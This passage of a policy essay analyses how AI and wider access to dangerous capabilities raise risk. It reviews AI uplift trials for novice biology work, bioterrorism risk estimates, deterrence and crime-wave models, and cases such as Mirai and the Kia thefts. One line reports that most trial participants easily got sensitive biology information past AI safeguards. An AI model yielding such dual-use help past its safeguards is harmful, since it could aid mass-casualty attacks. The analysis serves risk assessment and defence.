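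The limited evidence about individuals points to experts. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports on discussions among Swiss life scientists, some of whom argued that the tools had been available for years and had led to only one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters of 2001. Those letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself before he could stand trial. An insider like that has already completed most of the steps needed for an attack. More recently, Anthropic described five worrying uses of its AI model Claude for biology, all of which involved scientists (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). That may be partly because experts ask questions that look more alarming.

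Skilled people could be either less or more likely than novices to attempt an attack. Years of training give them a career to lose, and employers screen some of them. But people who know they could succeed are more likely to try, and a determined group can recruit or pay skilled people, as Aum did. If the second effect is stronger, novices hold back partly because they know they would fail, and a tool that made success realistic would increase both the number who try and the number who succeed.

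### What trials of AI help have found

Researchers can test whether AI makes novices more capable, and the results have changed quickly, but they cannot run an experiment to find out who would commit mass murder.

The first results were reassuring. OpenAI's 100-person experiment, whose data Walsh reused, found no statistically significant benefit from a chatbot. In December 2024 researchers from several universities and companies reviewed the evidence and concluded that current AI models did not pose an immediate risk. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that OpenAI had reversed its own assessment by April 2025.

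The early experiments were too weak to settle much. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. They propose measuring uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. If someone can do a task only with AI, this ratio is infinite, which they treat as the most serious warning. This case also matters most for access, because it means one more person can do the task.

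Two more studies came out in February 2026. One tested answering questions and solving problems on a screen, and the other tested work in a real laboratory.

The screen study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), came from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, did the coding tasks under just one of the two conditions. The AI models were among the best of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

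Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, although the experts had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices probably lowered the combined performance.

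Ten people did most of the study's written work, everyone knew whether they had AI, and a few participants found some of the questions online. These weaknesses don't seem enough to explain a fourfold difference, but they make its exact size doubtful.

The laboratory study was much bigger, and its main result was null. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The research organisation Active Site gave them an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to complete five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or help. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters off.

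Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher with AI. Pooling the results, they estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

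The modest gains did not compound along the chain, as they would have if AI had helped independently at every step. The pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was about 1.3, no higher than for a single task. Sandberg and Nelson's point about the hardest step may explain this. Participants got good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but poor help with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

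Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. That is a more ordinary explanation for the null result than the idea that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which no chatbot can supply. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so if bad advice was the main obstacle, the null result is already out of date. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works on these dangers professionally, but the transcripts are direct evidence about what went wrong. Only a new laboratory trial with current models could show how much novices gain from better advice.

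Some of the difficulty remained in late 2026. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the models AISI tested had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a small loop of DNA) from start to finish.

It is also unclear whether complete novices gain the most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no such effect on the cell-growing task, but 84% of their participants were in the bottom third of their scale of biology experience, so the trial was unlikely to detect one. If the review is right, AI widens access first among the tens of millions of people with a science degree, and later among everyone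 else.

### From ability to attacks

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research institute GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate risk from results like these. The paper considers only the scenario in which one person or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti, who also co-authored the Active Site trial, estimates how many people could make such a virus, how many of them would try, how many would avoid being caught, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people an epidemic would kill.

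Righetti then imagined an AI model that passes two tests. It enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and it helps people to draw up a satisfactory plan of attack. These are the central estimates for people's abilities and motives:

| | Biologists with a PhD and laboratory skills | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
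| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share able to make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, per million able, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try each year, per million able, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, after an allowance for those whom the police or other obstacles would stop. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. (These figures do not multiply out exactly, because each comes from a simulation that draws on wide ranges.)

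With or without AI, the epidemic has a one-in-five chance of taking off, and if it does, it kills about 2.5 million people. The peak therefore stays fixed, and the increase comes from a larger number of attacks. Much of it is due to wider access, since the number of capable people grows 11-fold. The rest comes from motive, because Righetti assumes that capable people who aren't PhD biologists become twice as likely to try. Righetti also considered an AI model that helps people discover dangerous new viruses. That would raise the peak as well, and expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year.

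Sandberg and Nelson's crossover appears here too. In a rough calculation from the table that ignores the chance of being stopped, the PhD biologists make about half of all baseline attempts. With AI, they make twice as many attempts, but their share falls to about a tenth.

The Active Site trial offers a partial check on whether mid-2025 models passed the first test. It found no increase in completion, let alone one of ten percentage points. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the result is very uncertain. At the edge of the trial's confidence interval, the completion rate with AI would be about 17%, roughly ten points above the rate without it. The comparison is also loose because participants used a safe stand-in for a dangerous virus and had a laboratory and materials that a lone attacker would have to obtain.

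The model's weakest inputs are its estimates of how often people with the capability would try to use it. These come from case studies, comparisons with other crimes and Righetti's own judgement. For people outside science, the estimate is one attempt a year per hundred million able people. The rates are well below the one-in-a-million yearly chance that *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* assumed for trying to end civilisation, even though killing millions is a lesser aim. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they had no more data on such people than Righetti did. With AI, the range for that chance is 0.15% to 13% a year.

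### Lone attackers, groups and states

Cassidy Nelson, who built the chain model with Sandberg, thinks the field now worries too much about lone attackers. In an article quoted in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, approve of AI companies preparing for pandemics but call the field "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". They say states and terrorist groups get dangerously little scrutiny.

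Righetti would partly agree, and says that anthrax and state programmes need their own analysis. The focus on individuals is also defensible, because a chatbot can add little to the knowledge of an established state programme, so it makes sense to look for uplift among novices.

But that defence leaves out everyone between the two extremes. A group like Aum already has the motive, the money and the premises, and may be failing at only one or two steps. Good technical advice might be enough for it to succeed, whereas a lone novice with the same advice would still have several steps left. Bostrom similarly argues that if nuclear weapons were "moderately easy" to make, most cities would survive, but the threat from groups like Aum or al-Qaeda would grow substantially. Some states are in the same position as these groups. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*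 (James Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It also finds that developers often don't state which kind of attacker their safety tests assume.

The trials mostly model a novice working alone. Active Site's participants had to work independently, with email and messaging blocked. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger study, in which 527 red teams played the attacker across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That study also recruited only people without expertise in the weapon concerned. None of these studies tested a well-funded team that included a trained virologist, as Aum's did.

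## Which threats appear only when many people hold a capability?

Some threats barely exist while only a few people hold a capability but grow as more people gain it, even if no single user becomes more dangerous. With many possible attackers, a victim may be unable to tell who is responsible, police may run out of time, and emergencies may overlap. Wider access also means that more well-meaning people could make a terrible mistake, and that small harms can add up to a large one.

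With some of these threats, harm grows faster than *N*, the number of people who can act, because other factors in the formula *N* × *a* × *s* × *h* rise too. Weaker deterrence may lead each person to attack more often, which raises *a*, and overstretched responders may contain less of the damage, which raises *h*.

### Hiding among the suspects

Deterrence depends on attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, because a victim who doesn't know whom to punish cannot make a convincing threat. Attribution is easy if only one country could have launched the attack, and it gets harder with every additional suspect. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) show in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because they come under less suspicion.

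In one model of deterrence, a defender faces *n* potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, which it can take or decline. The defender then sees some evidence, such as the location of a server or the style of the code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The defender may miss an attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker.

If we leave out false alarms, the defender's belief that attacker *i* is guilty is:

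*p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / (*p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*e*ₙ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance that attacker *i* takes an opportunity to attack, and *e*ᵢ is the chance that an attack by *i* would leave the evidence the defender found. The defender gains *y* from retaliating against the guilty attacker and loses 1 − *y* from retaliating against an innocent one. Retaliating against *i* is therefore worthwhile only if the defender's belief that *i* is guilty exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.4, for example, the defender has to be more than 60% sure.

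In the simplest case, all the suspects are equally likely to attack and the evidence fits each of them equally well, so each of the *n* suspects is guilty with probability 1/*n*. A lone suspect is certainly guilty, and the defender retaliates. With two suspects, each is guilty with probability 50%, so the defender does nothing and neither has to fear retaliation.

Evidence usually does favour someone, but the same evidence becomes less convincing as the number of suspects grows. Suppose investigators find a piece of code that one particular suspect would leave behind in 90% of its attacks, and that each of the others would leave in 1%. If all are equally likely to attack, the formula gives:

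| Number of suspects | Belief that the particular suspect is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.009% |

A defender who needs to be more than 60% sure would retaliate with 50 suspects but not with 70.

Baliga and colleagues, however, held the number of suspects fixed. Their main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, others attack more too. Suppose that A and B each attack at 20% of their opportunities. If an attack occurs and the evidence favours neither, each is equally likely to be the culprit. If A starts attacking at 60% of its opportunities, the defender's beliefs shift to 75% for A and 25% for B, so the defender retaliates more against A and less against B. B then faces less risk from attacking and does so more often.

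B may still suffer more retaliation overall, because the defender will sometimes blame B for A's extra attacks. But B cannot prevent those mistakes by holding back, so they don't affect its decision. B considers how much its own attack would add to its risk of punishment, and that has fallen.

Attackers can also encourage confusion about who is responsible. Baliga and colleagues cite American officials who said that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it already had a reputation for hacking. Baliga says in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that once Russia looks hostile, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

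This result can be extended to wider access. In the model, an attacker is more aggressive if it stands to gain more from attacking, relative to the harm it would suffer from retaliation. Someone who lacks the capability gains nothing from trying, and so is a potential attacker who never attacks. Acquiring the capability raises the possible gain, which in the model is the same as becoming more aggressive. All the other attackers should then attack at least as often as before. This extension is an inference from the paper, which contains no experiment with new entrants and doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

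A case from February 1998 shows how the confusion can arise. As the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified Pentagon computers at bases across the country. John Hamre, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. The investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, found that the intruders had gone through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, the Defense Department at first attributed the attacks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The National Security Archive (2023), which collects declassified documents, describes only a strong suspicion of Iraq.

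The intruders were two teenagers in California and a slightly older one in Israel who was guiding them. CBS News' *A Hack In The Military's Armor* quotes another teenage hacker as saying "it was just a common exploit, you know, anybody could do it". Downloading the tool from the internet took about 30 seconds.

The timing and the Emirati connection were poor evidence against Iraq because so many people could have broken into those computers and left the same trail. They would have been good evidence if only intelligence services had been able to do it. Nobody bombed Iraq over the intrusions, and investigators found the culprits within about three weeks, so wide access delayed attribution in this case but did not prevent it.

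Baliga and colleagues argue that the United States would be better off not detecting the amateurs at all if the mistake made it reluctant to respond to genuine Iraqi attacks. Detection would not deter the amateurs, but it would add false leads and make Iraq harder to blame.

Better detection can therefore weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In a hypothetical example, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack Iran, and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but many of the attacks it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer trust the signs of a Saudi attack, so it stops retaliating when it sees them. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes the signs of an Israeli attack less reliable too. In the end, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

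Aggression spreads less readily from one attacker to others if the defender can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. When A becomes more aggressive, each attack by B also harms the defender more, because the defender may retaliate against A by mistake. The defender then has more reason to deter B, and can promise to retaliate against B more often than it would want to after an attack. Such a commitment is easier for a government with a published military doctrine than for a company or a hospital.

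Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Punishment doesn't deter them, so a weaker threat of retaliation wouldn't change what they do. But a state that does fear retaliation could attack and hope they get blamed, so even a few of them among those who gain the capability might make other attackers bolder.

### Too many offenders to punish

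If every attacker in Baliga and colleagues' model becomes twice as likely to attack, each remains at least as suspect as before and faces at least as much retaliation for an attack. By contrast, if everyone offends twice as often and the number of police officers stays the same, each offence is less likely to be punished because the police have less time to spend on it.

*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) models two people and an authority that can investigate only one of them. Suppose a crime is worth $70 to each person and the penalty is $100. If only one of them commits it, the authority has imperfect evidence and investigates the right person 90% of the time. The expected penalty is $90, so the crime doesn't pay. If both commit it, each has a 50% chance of escaping investigation, so the expected penalty falls to $50 and the crime pays.

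Both outcomes sustain themselves, because each person stays honest if the other does and offends if the other does. Economists call such outcomes equilibria, and models of this kind often have one with little crime and another with a lot. Bond and Hagerty note that many earlier authors, including Joel Schrag and Suzanne Scotchmer, had found the same pattern. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) illustrates it with a classroom. A teacher can deal with one child who throws a spitball, but if several are fighting or throwing things, all of them learn that they can get away with it.

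Wider access can make a crime profitable by lowering each offender's chance of punishment. Suppose the police can catch and punish 100 offenders a year, a crime earns the offender $2,000, and the penalty costs $10,000. The crime pays on average if the chance of punishment is below 20%, which happens once there are more than 500 offenders a year.

If only 400 people can commit the crime, a crime wave can't last, because even if all 400 offend, each has a 25% chance of punishment and would do better to stop. If 10,000 people can commit it, the low-crime equilibrium still exists, because the police can catch every offender while there are few of them. But there is also a high-crime equilibrium, in which all 10,000 offend and each has a 1% chance of punishment.

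Wider access therefore makes the crime wave possible but doesn't necessarily start it. Something still has to push the number of offenders above 500, such as a riot, a rumour that the police are busy, or a group of people who offend whatever the risk. Such a group would need to be just over 5% of 10,000 people able to act, but only just over 0.05% of a million. With a group that large, the low-crime equilibrium would disappear.

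This can happen even if offenders don't know the true chance of punishment. *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (Sah, 1990) models people who estimate that chance largely from their own experience and that of their acquaintances. As a result, past crime affects present crime, and two groups in similar economic conditions can have quite different crime rates. With a newly available tool, the first users to escape punishment could persuade their friends that the risk of punishment is low.

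*A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* (Tabarrok, 1997) shows that feedback between people's decisions to commit crime can be powerful even if everybody is well informed. Under one set of assumptions, a change that tempts one person into more crime raises total crime by *n* times that person's initial response, where *n* is the number of people in the model. These assumptions are extreme, though, because people react to each other almost as strongly as they could without the feedback running out of control.

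The model also implies that a temporary effort can have lasting results. Tabarrok's example is graffiti on the New York subway. When the city cleaned a few cars at a time, vandals soon covered them again. After it cleaned nearly all of them within a short period, the cars stayed cleaner.

That anecdote fits the theory, but the statistical evidence is mixed. Rasmusen (1995), in *Stigma and Self-Fulfilling Expectations of Criminality*, compares the theory with American crime rates. Between 1960 and 1980, crimes per young person rose by 51% while prisoners per crime fell by 58%, roughly as the theory predicts. By 1990, prisoners per crime had almost recovered, yet crimes per young person were 166% higher than in 1960. If a falling chance of punishment had been the main cause, restoring it should have reduced crime. Rasmusen concludes that this kind of overload can explain how a society tips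 from low to high crime, but not what happened in the United States over those 30 years.

Even a clear link between low arrest rates and high crime would be hard to interpret. *The Effect of the Police on Crime* points out that a low risk of arrest may encourage crime, but high crime may also overwhelm the police and lower the arrest rate. The crime-wave models depend on both effects, and a simple correlation doesn't establish either.

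The evidence that offenders influence each other is better. *Crime and Social Interactions* finds that crime rates vary more between places than local conditions can explain, and attributes much of the variation to people's effects on one another. These effects are largest for petty crimes such as theft. So a crime wave seems most plausible for capabilities like online fraud or hacking small companies, where offences are numerous and each gets little police attention. It seems less plausible for mass murder, because governments would not limit their attention in the same way after a few attempts.

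Tabarrok acknowledges that the public may also pay for more police as crime rises, but thinks this tends to happen slowly. If access to a capability spreads in months and police budgets change once a year, crime could pass the tipping point before the extra officers arrive.

### Several emergencies at once

Each attack can do more harm when responders are overloaded, even if attackers are no more capable than before and don't consider the responders' workload. A team that would normally contain an intrusion in a day may take a week if it is already dealing with two others.

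The number of emergencies under way at any moment depends on how often they start and how long they last. If six start each year and each lasts a month, the average is 0.5. If 24 start each year, the average is 2. When emergencies start independently of one another, the number under way follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. For an average of *m*, the chance that three or more are under way is:

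1 − *e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2)

The terms in brackets account for the cases of none, one and two. For responders who can handle two emergencies at once, this is the chance of being overloaded:

| Average number under way | Chance of three or more at once |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 4 | 76% |

If wider access raised the average number of emergencies from 0.5 to 2 a day, overload would become about 22 times as likely. Responders would be overloaded for nearly four months a year instead of about five days.

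Long emergencies are worse in this respect than short ones. A network intrusion may be over in a week, but an epidemic can last for years. One two-year epidemic starting every four years would be enough to keep the average number of emergencies under way at 0.5.

The independence assumption probably makes these figures too low. Attackers may copy each other, exploit the same newly discovered flaw, or wait until responders are busy. If emergencies always came in groups of three that started and ended together, and the average number under way were still 0.5, the chance of overload would be about 15% instead of 1.4%.

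Solar Sunrise is a mild example of bad timing. The Pentagon had to set up a crisis team for the intrusions while it was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf. The intruders had reached systems that handled logistics and administration for such deployments, so the two problems could have made each other worse, though there is no sign that the deployment suffered.

If responders have time to add capacity, they can more than offset an increase in emergencies. Suppose the average number of emergencies rises from 0.5 to 2, and a single pool of responders also quadruples its capacity, from two emergencies at once to eight. The chance of overload then falls from 1.4% to about 0.02%, because a large pool copes better with random peaks than a small one. The danger arises when capacity stays fixed while emergencies increase. Bond and Hagerty observe that tax offices, regulators and police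 forces cannot add staff at short notice, and presumably neither can epidemiology teams or firms that recover hacked networks. Responders in different countries or companies may also be unable to pool their efforts.

### Mistakes by people who mean well

Wider access can cause a disaster even if nobody wants one. Suppose many research groups can each publish a finding that seems useful but would do great harm. Even if 99% of them recognize the danger and withhold it, a single group that misjudges it can cause the harm by publishing. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

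If each of *n* groups independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That chance rises from 4.9% with 5 groups to 63% with 100, even though the individual groups are no more careless.

Suppose each group estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if its estimate is positive. The true value is far enough below zero that only one estimate in a hundred comes out positive. Because one group is enough to publish, the most optimistic group decides the outcome. The most optimistic of 100 groups will usually be further from the truth than the most optimistic of five, even though the estimates are right on average in both cases.

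*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of a team that wants to release an AI model with biological research abilities. The model could speed up research and save lives, but somebody might adapt it to develop a weapon. The team least worried by risk may decide the outcome for everyone by releasing its model, even if most other teams disagree. Nobody can recall the model after its release, even if that team turns out to be wrong.

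The curse is weaker if groups tend to make the same mistakes. If all 100 rely on one expert who has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a mistaken release is 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if they judged independently. The curse also matters less when others can undo the action. When publishing would be good, wider access makes it more likely that some group will do it. Whether wider access helps or harms therefore depends on how often the groups face harmful choices that look attractive.

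Groups can also agree not to act alone. If five groups publish only when at least three of them are in favour, and their errors are independent, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 4.9% to about one in 100,000. Requiring consent from several people mattered during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine both agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Their consent would have been enough on another submarine, but Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

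Such rules are much easier to set up among five laboratories than among a million people. The five laboratories can find each other, compare evidence and notice if one breaks the agreement. In a large population, many people will not know that others have considered the same action and rejected it. When they see that nobody has done it, they may conclude that others missed an opportunity.

Accidents can happen even when nobody misjudges whether to act. A laboratory may handle a dangerous pathogen for good reasons, with sensible precautions, and still let it escape. If each laboratory had a one-in-1,000 chance of an escape each year, ten laboratories would have about a 1% chance of at least one escape, and 1,000 laboratories would have a 63% chance. These rates are illustrative, and the true risk would differ between laboratories. If newcomers have less training or worse equipment than the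 first holders, the total risk would rise faster than the number of laboratories.

Even experienced organisations have serious accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and warn that an AI developer could accidentally leak a dangerous model. Threats of punishment do little to prevent accidents that come from bad luck rather than carelessness. Better equipment, better training and limits on how many places do the most dangerous work can reduce the risk of these accidents.

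### Small harms that add up

Some capabilities are dangerous only because many people use them. Each use does slight damage, most users mean no harm, and no single user could cause a disaster. Bostrom includes this among the ways technology could devastate civilisation, and calls it a *type-2b vulnerability*. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

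A widely held technology creates a vulnerability if it gives a great many people an incentive to do something slightly damaging, the combined damage would be devastating, and no authority can stop them. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming. If the climate were much more sensitive to carbon dioxide, or if fossil fuels were more abundant and cheaper, giving people a stronger reason to burn them, ordinary activities such as driving and heating could add up to a catastrophe.

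Suppose each of a million people can do something that earns them $100 and causes $1,000 of damage, spread equally among all of them. One person's action costs everybody a tenth of a cent, and hardly anyone notices. If all million people do it, each gains $100 and loses $1,000. Yet each has a reason to continue, because stopping would mean giving up $100 to save themselves a tenth of a cent.

If only ten people could take part in the same activity, they could cost everyone at most one cent each. The damage to each person here rises in proportion to the number of users, so wider access doesn't make each act more harmful. In real systems, wider access may also increase the harm from each act. For example, a river can absorb the waste from a few factories with little damage but lose most of its fish once there are many more.

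This danger arises when very large numbers of people act on ordinary motives, unlike the "easy nukes" case, in which one person in a million might be enough to destroy a city. Screening users for malice would therefore achieve almost nothing, but people with ordinary motives respond to incentives. In the example, a tax of slightly more than $100 on each action would stop nearly everyone, whereas no tax would deter a person who wanted to destroy civilisation.

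Getting an authority to impose and enforce the tax is difficult. If the harm crosses borders, each country gains by leaving its own users alone, just as each user gains by carrying on. Enforcement can also run into the attribution problem. Baliga and colleagues give the example of pollution, where a regulator may be able to measure how dirty a river is without knowing which factory is responsible. With a million small contributors, even perfect attribution might not help much, since pursuing any one of them could cost more than the damage that person did.

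## What happened in the past when a known capability reached more people?

Harm usually rose, but by very different amounts. After software flaws were published, the number of attacks multiplied by between 2 and 100,000. When the code behind a large network of hijacked devices became public, more people ran such networks, but the number of hijacked devices hardly changed. Thefts of certain cars rose sevenfold after a method of stealing them spread on social media.

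In other cases, access narrowed. Police closed websites that sell online attacks, but the attacks returned within about six weeks. Suicides in Sri Lanka fell for years after the country banned its most toxic pesticides. In all five cases, somebody could already do the harmful thing, and the number of other people who could do it changed.

### Software flaws before and after publication

A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that nobody has disclosed publicly, so no fix exists and anti-virus programs do not recognise the attack. Usually only a few attackers know of the flaw. Once somebody discloses it, anyone with enough skill can write an attack or copy an existing one.

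In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched old download records for those files. If a file had appeared before the flaw was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack. They found 18 flaws exploited in this way from 2008 to 2011, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

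For 15 of the 18 flaws, attackers had reached no more than 102 of the 11 million computers by the time of disclosure. The other three included the flaws behind the Stuxnet and Conficker worms, which had spread much further. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The number of distinct malicious files rose at least 183-fold, which Bilge and Dumitras attribute mostly to other criminals reusing attacks already known to work.

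The study compares attacks on each flaw before and after disclosure, but it measures the two periods differently. Before disclosure it counts only downloads of files that Symantec later learned to recognise, and afterwards it counts anti-virus detections. The early figures would miss attackers who used a custom file for each victim, so the increase is probably overstated. An error of a factor of ten would make little difference for the flaws with the largest increases, but it would eliminate the increase for those with the smallest. The method also missed 24 of the 31 zero-day flaws that Symantec's own analysts had reported for those years.

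A rise in attacks also doesn't show how many of the attackers were new. People who already know about a secret flaw have a reason to use it heavily once they expect it to become public. In the two weeks before the disclosure of a flaw used against the security company RSA in 2011, attackers sent the same file to 15 organisations. More attacks don't necessarily cause proportionally more damage, because disclosure also lets owners fix their machines.

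### Mirai

Mirai, malware that appeared in August 2016, hijacked internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers to form a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one person's control. It broke into them by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Its operators used the botnet for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with so much traffic that it stops working. On 30 September, Mirai's author posted the source code on a hacking forum.

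In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked infected devices from the botnet's start until the end of February 2017. They could recognize these devices because Mirai searched for new victims in an unusual way, which showed up in traffic to a large block of monitored internet addresses. They also used the malicious files they collected to work out which control servers belonged together.

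The number of operators grew. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers over the whole period that shared no infrastructure. The original botnet dominated until mid-October, when two newer ones overtook it. On 21 October, one of these attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and cut many people off from Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. That botnet became the largest by one measure, although its operators had made no visible improvements to the published code.

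The release barely changed the number of infected devices. The number had settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, before the release. It briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after one group added a new way to infect home routers, and then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. The most powerful attack in the study, 623 gigabits per second against the security journalist Brian Krebs, also happened nine days before the release.

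The botnet operators were competing for the same devices. Restarting a device removed the infection but left the device open to whoever found it next, and Mirai shut down rival malware on any machine it entered. Some operators attacked each other's control servers. Much as in the overgrazing that Herley and Florencio described among phishers, more people took part but there was little more for them to take.

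This evidence is limited because there is no comparison group. Nobody knows how many rivals would have written something similar without the code. Two groups of servers could also belong to the same person. The record of attack commands starts only three days before the release, so its 15,194 attacks cannot be compared with an earlier period.

Five months may also be too short. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) reports that counts of malware for connected devices rose from about 13,000 in 2016 to 34,000 in 2017 and 81,000 in 2018. Reuse of Mirai's code accounts for part of that rise, but the count grows whenever somebody alters a file, so it is a poor measure of the number of attackers or the damage they did.

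### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The car thefts come closest to a proper experiment. Most Kias and Hyundais sold in the United States from 2011 to 2021 had no immobiliser, the device that stops an engine from starting without the right key. Teenagers in Milwaukee found an easy way to steal these cars and filmed themselves doing it. Their videos became popular nationwide in June 2022, which taught the method to many more people without making the cars any easier to steal.

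*Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) compared thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of all other makes in 60 large cities. The two had moved in parallel until June 2022. Over the next 15 months, Kia and Hyundai thefts rose by more than 600% relative to other makes, which amounted to about 64,000 extra thefts. Rollins left out Milwaukee, Los Angeles and Denver, where thieves seem to have known the method already.

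Thefts of other makes seem to have risen too. If they had fallen because thieves switched to Kias, the comparison would exaggerate the effect. Rollins also compared cities whose residents had many Facebook friends in Milwaukee, and so were more likely to see the videos, with cities whose residents had few. After six months, the well-connected cities had 22% more vehicle thefts in total and 16% more arrests for them. Of every six extra cars stolen there, five were Kias or Hyundais and one was another make. Rollins suggests that overstretched police may explain the extra thefts of other makes, which would be a small real example of the overload that crime-wave models describe.

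Other kinds of crime did not change, so the extra thefts seem to be additional crimes rather than replacements for others, such as burglary. Arrests rose most among men aged 18 to 25. *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts*, from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, suggests that thieves abandoned most of the cars after joyriding, since breaking the ignition damages a car too much for easy resale. Abandoning the cars fits newcomers to car theft better than professionals.

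The main weakness is that the videos taught a method and also made the thefts fashionable, so a teenager who stole a Kia could win attention by posting another video. Rollins acknowledges this and cannot separate the two effects. In the earlier formula, the videos raised both the number of people who could act and the number of attempts each made. A dull technical document describing the same method would probably have led to fewer thefts.

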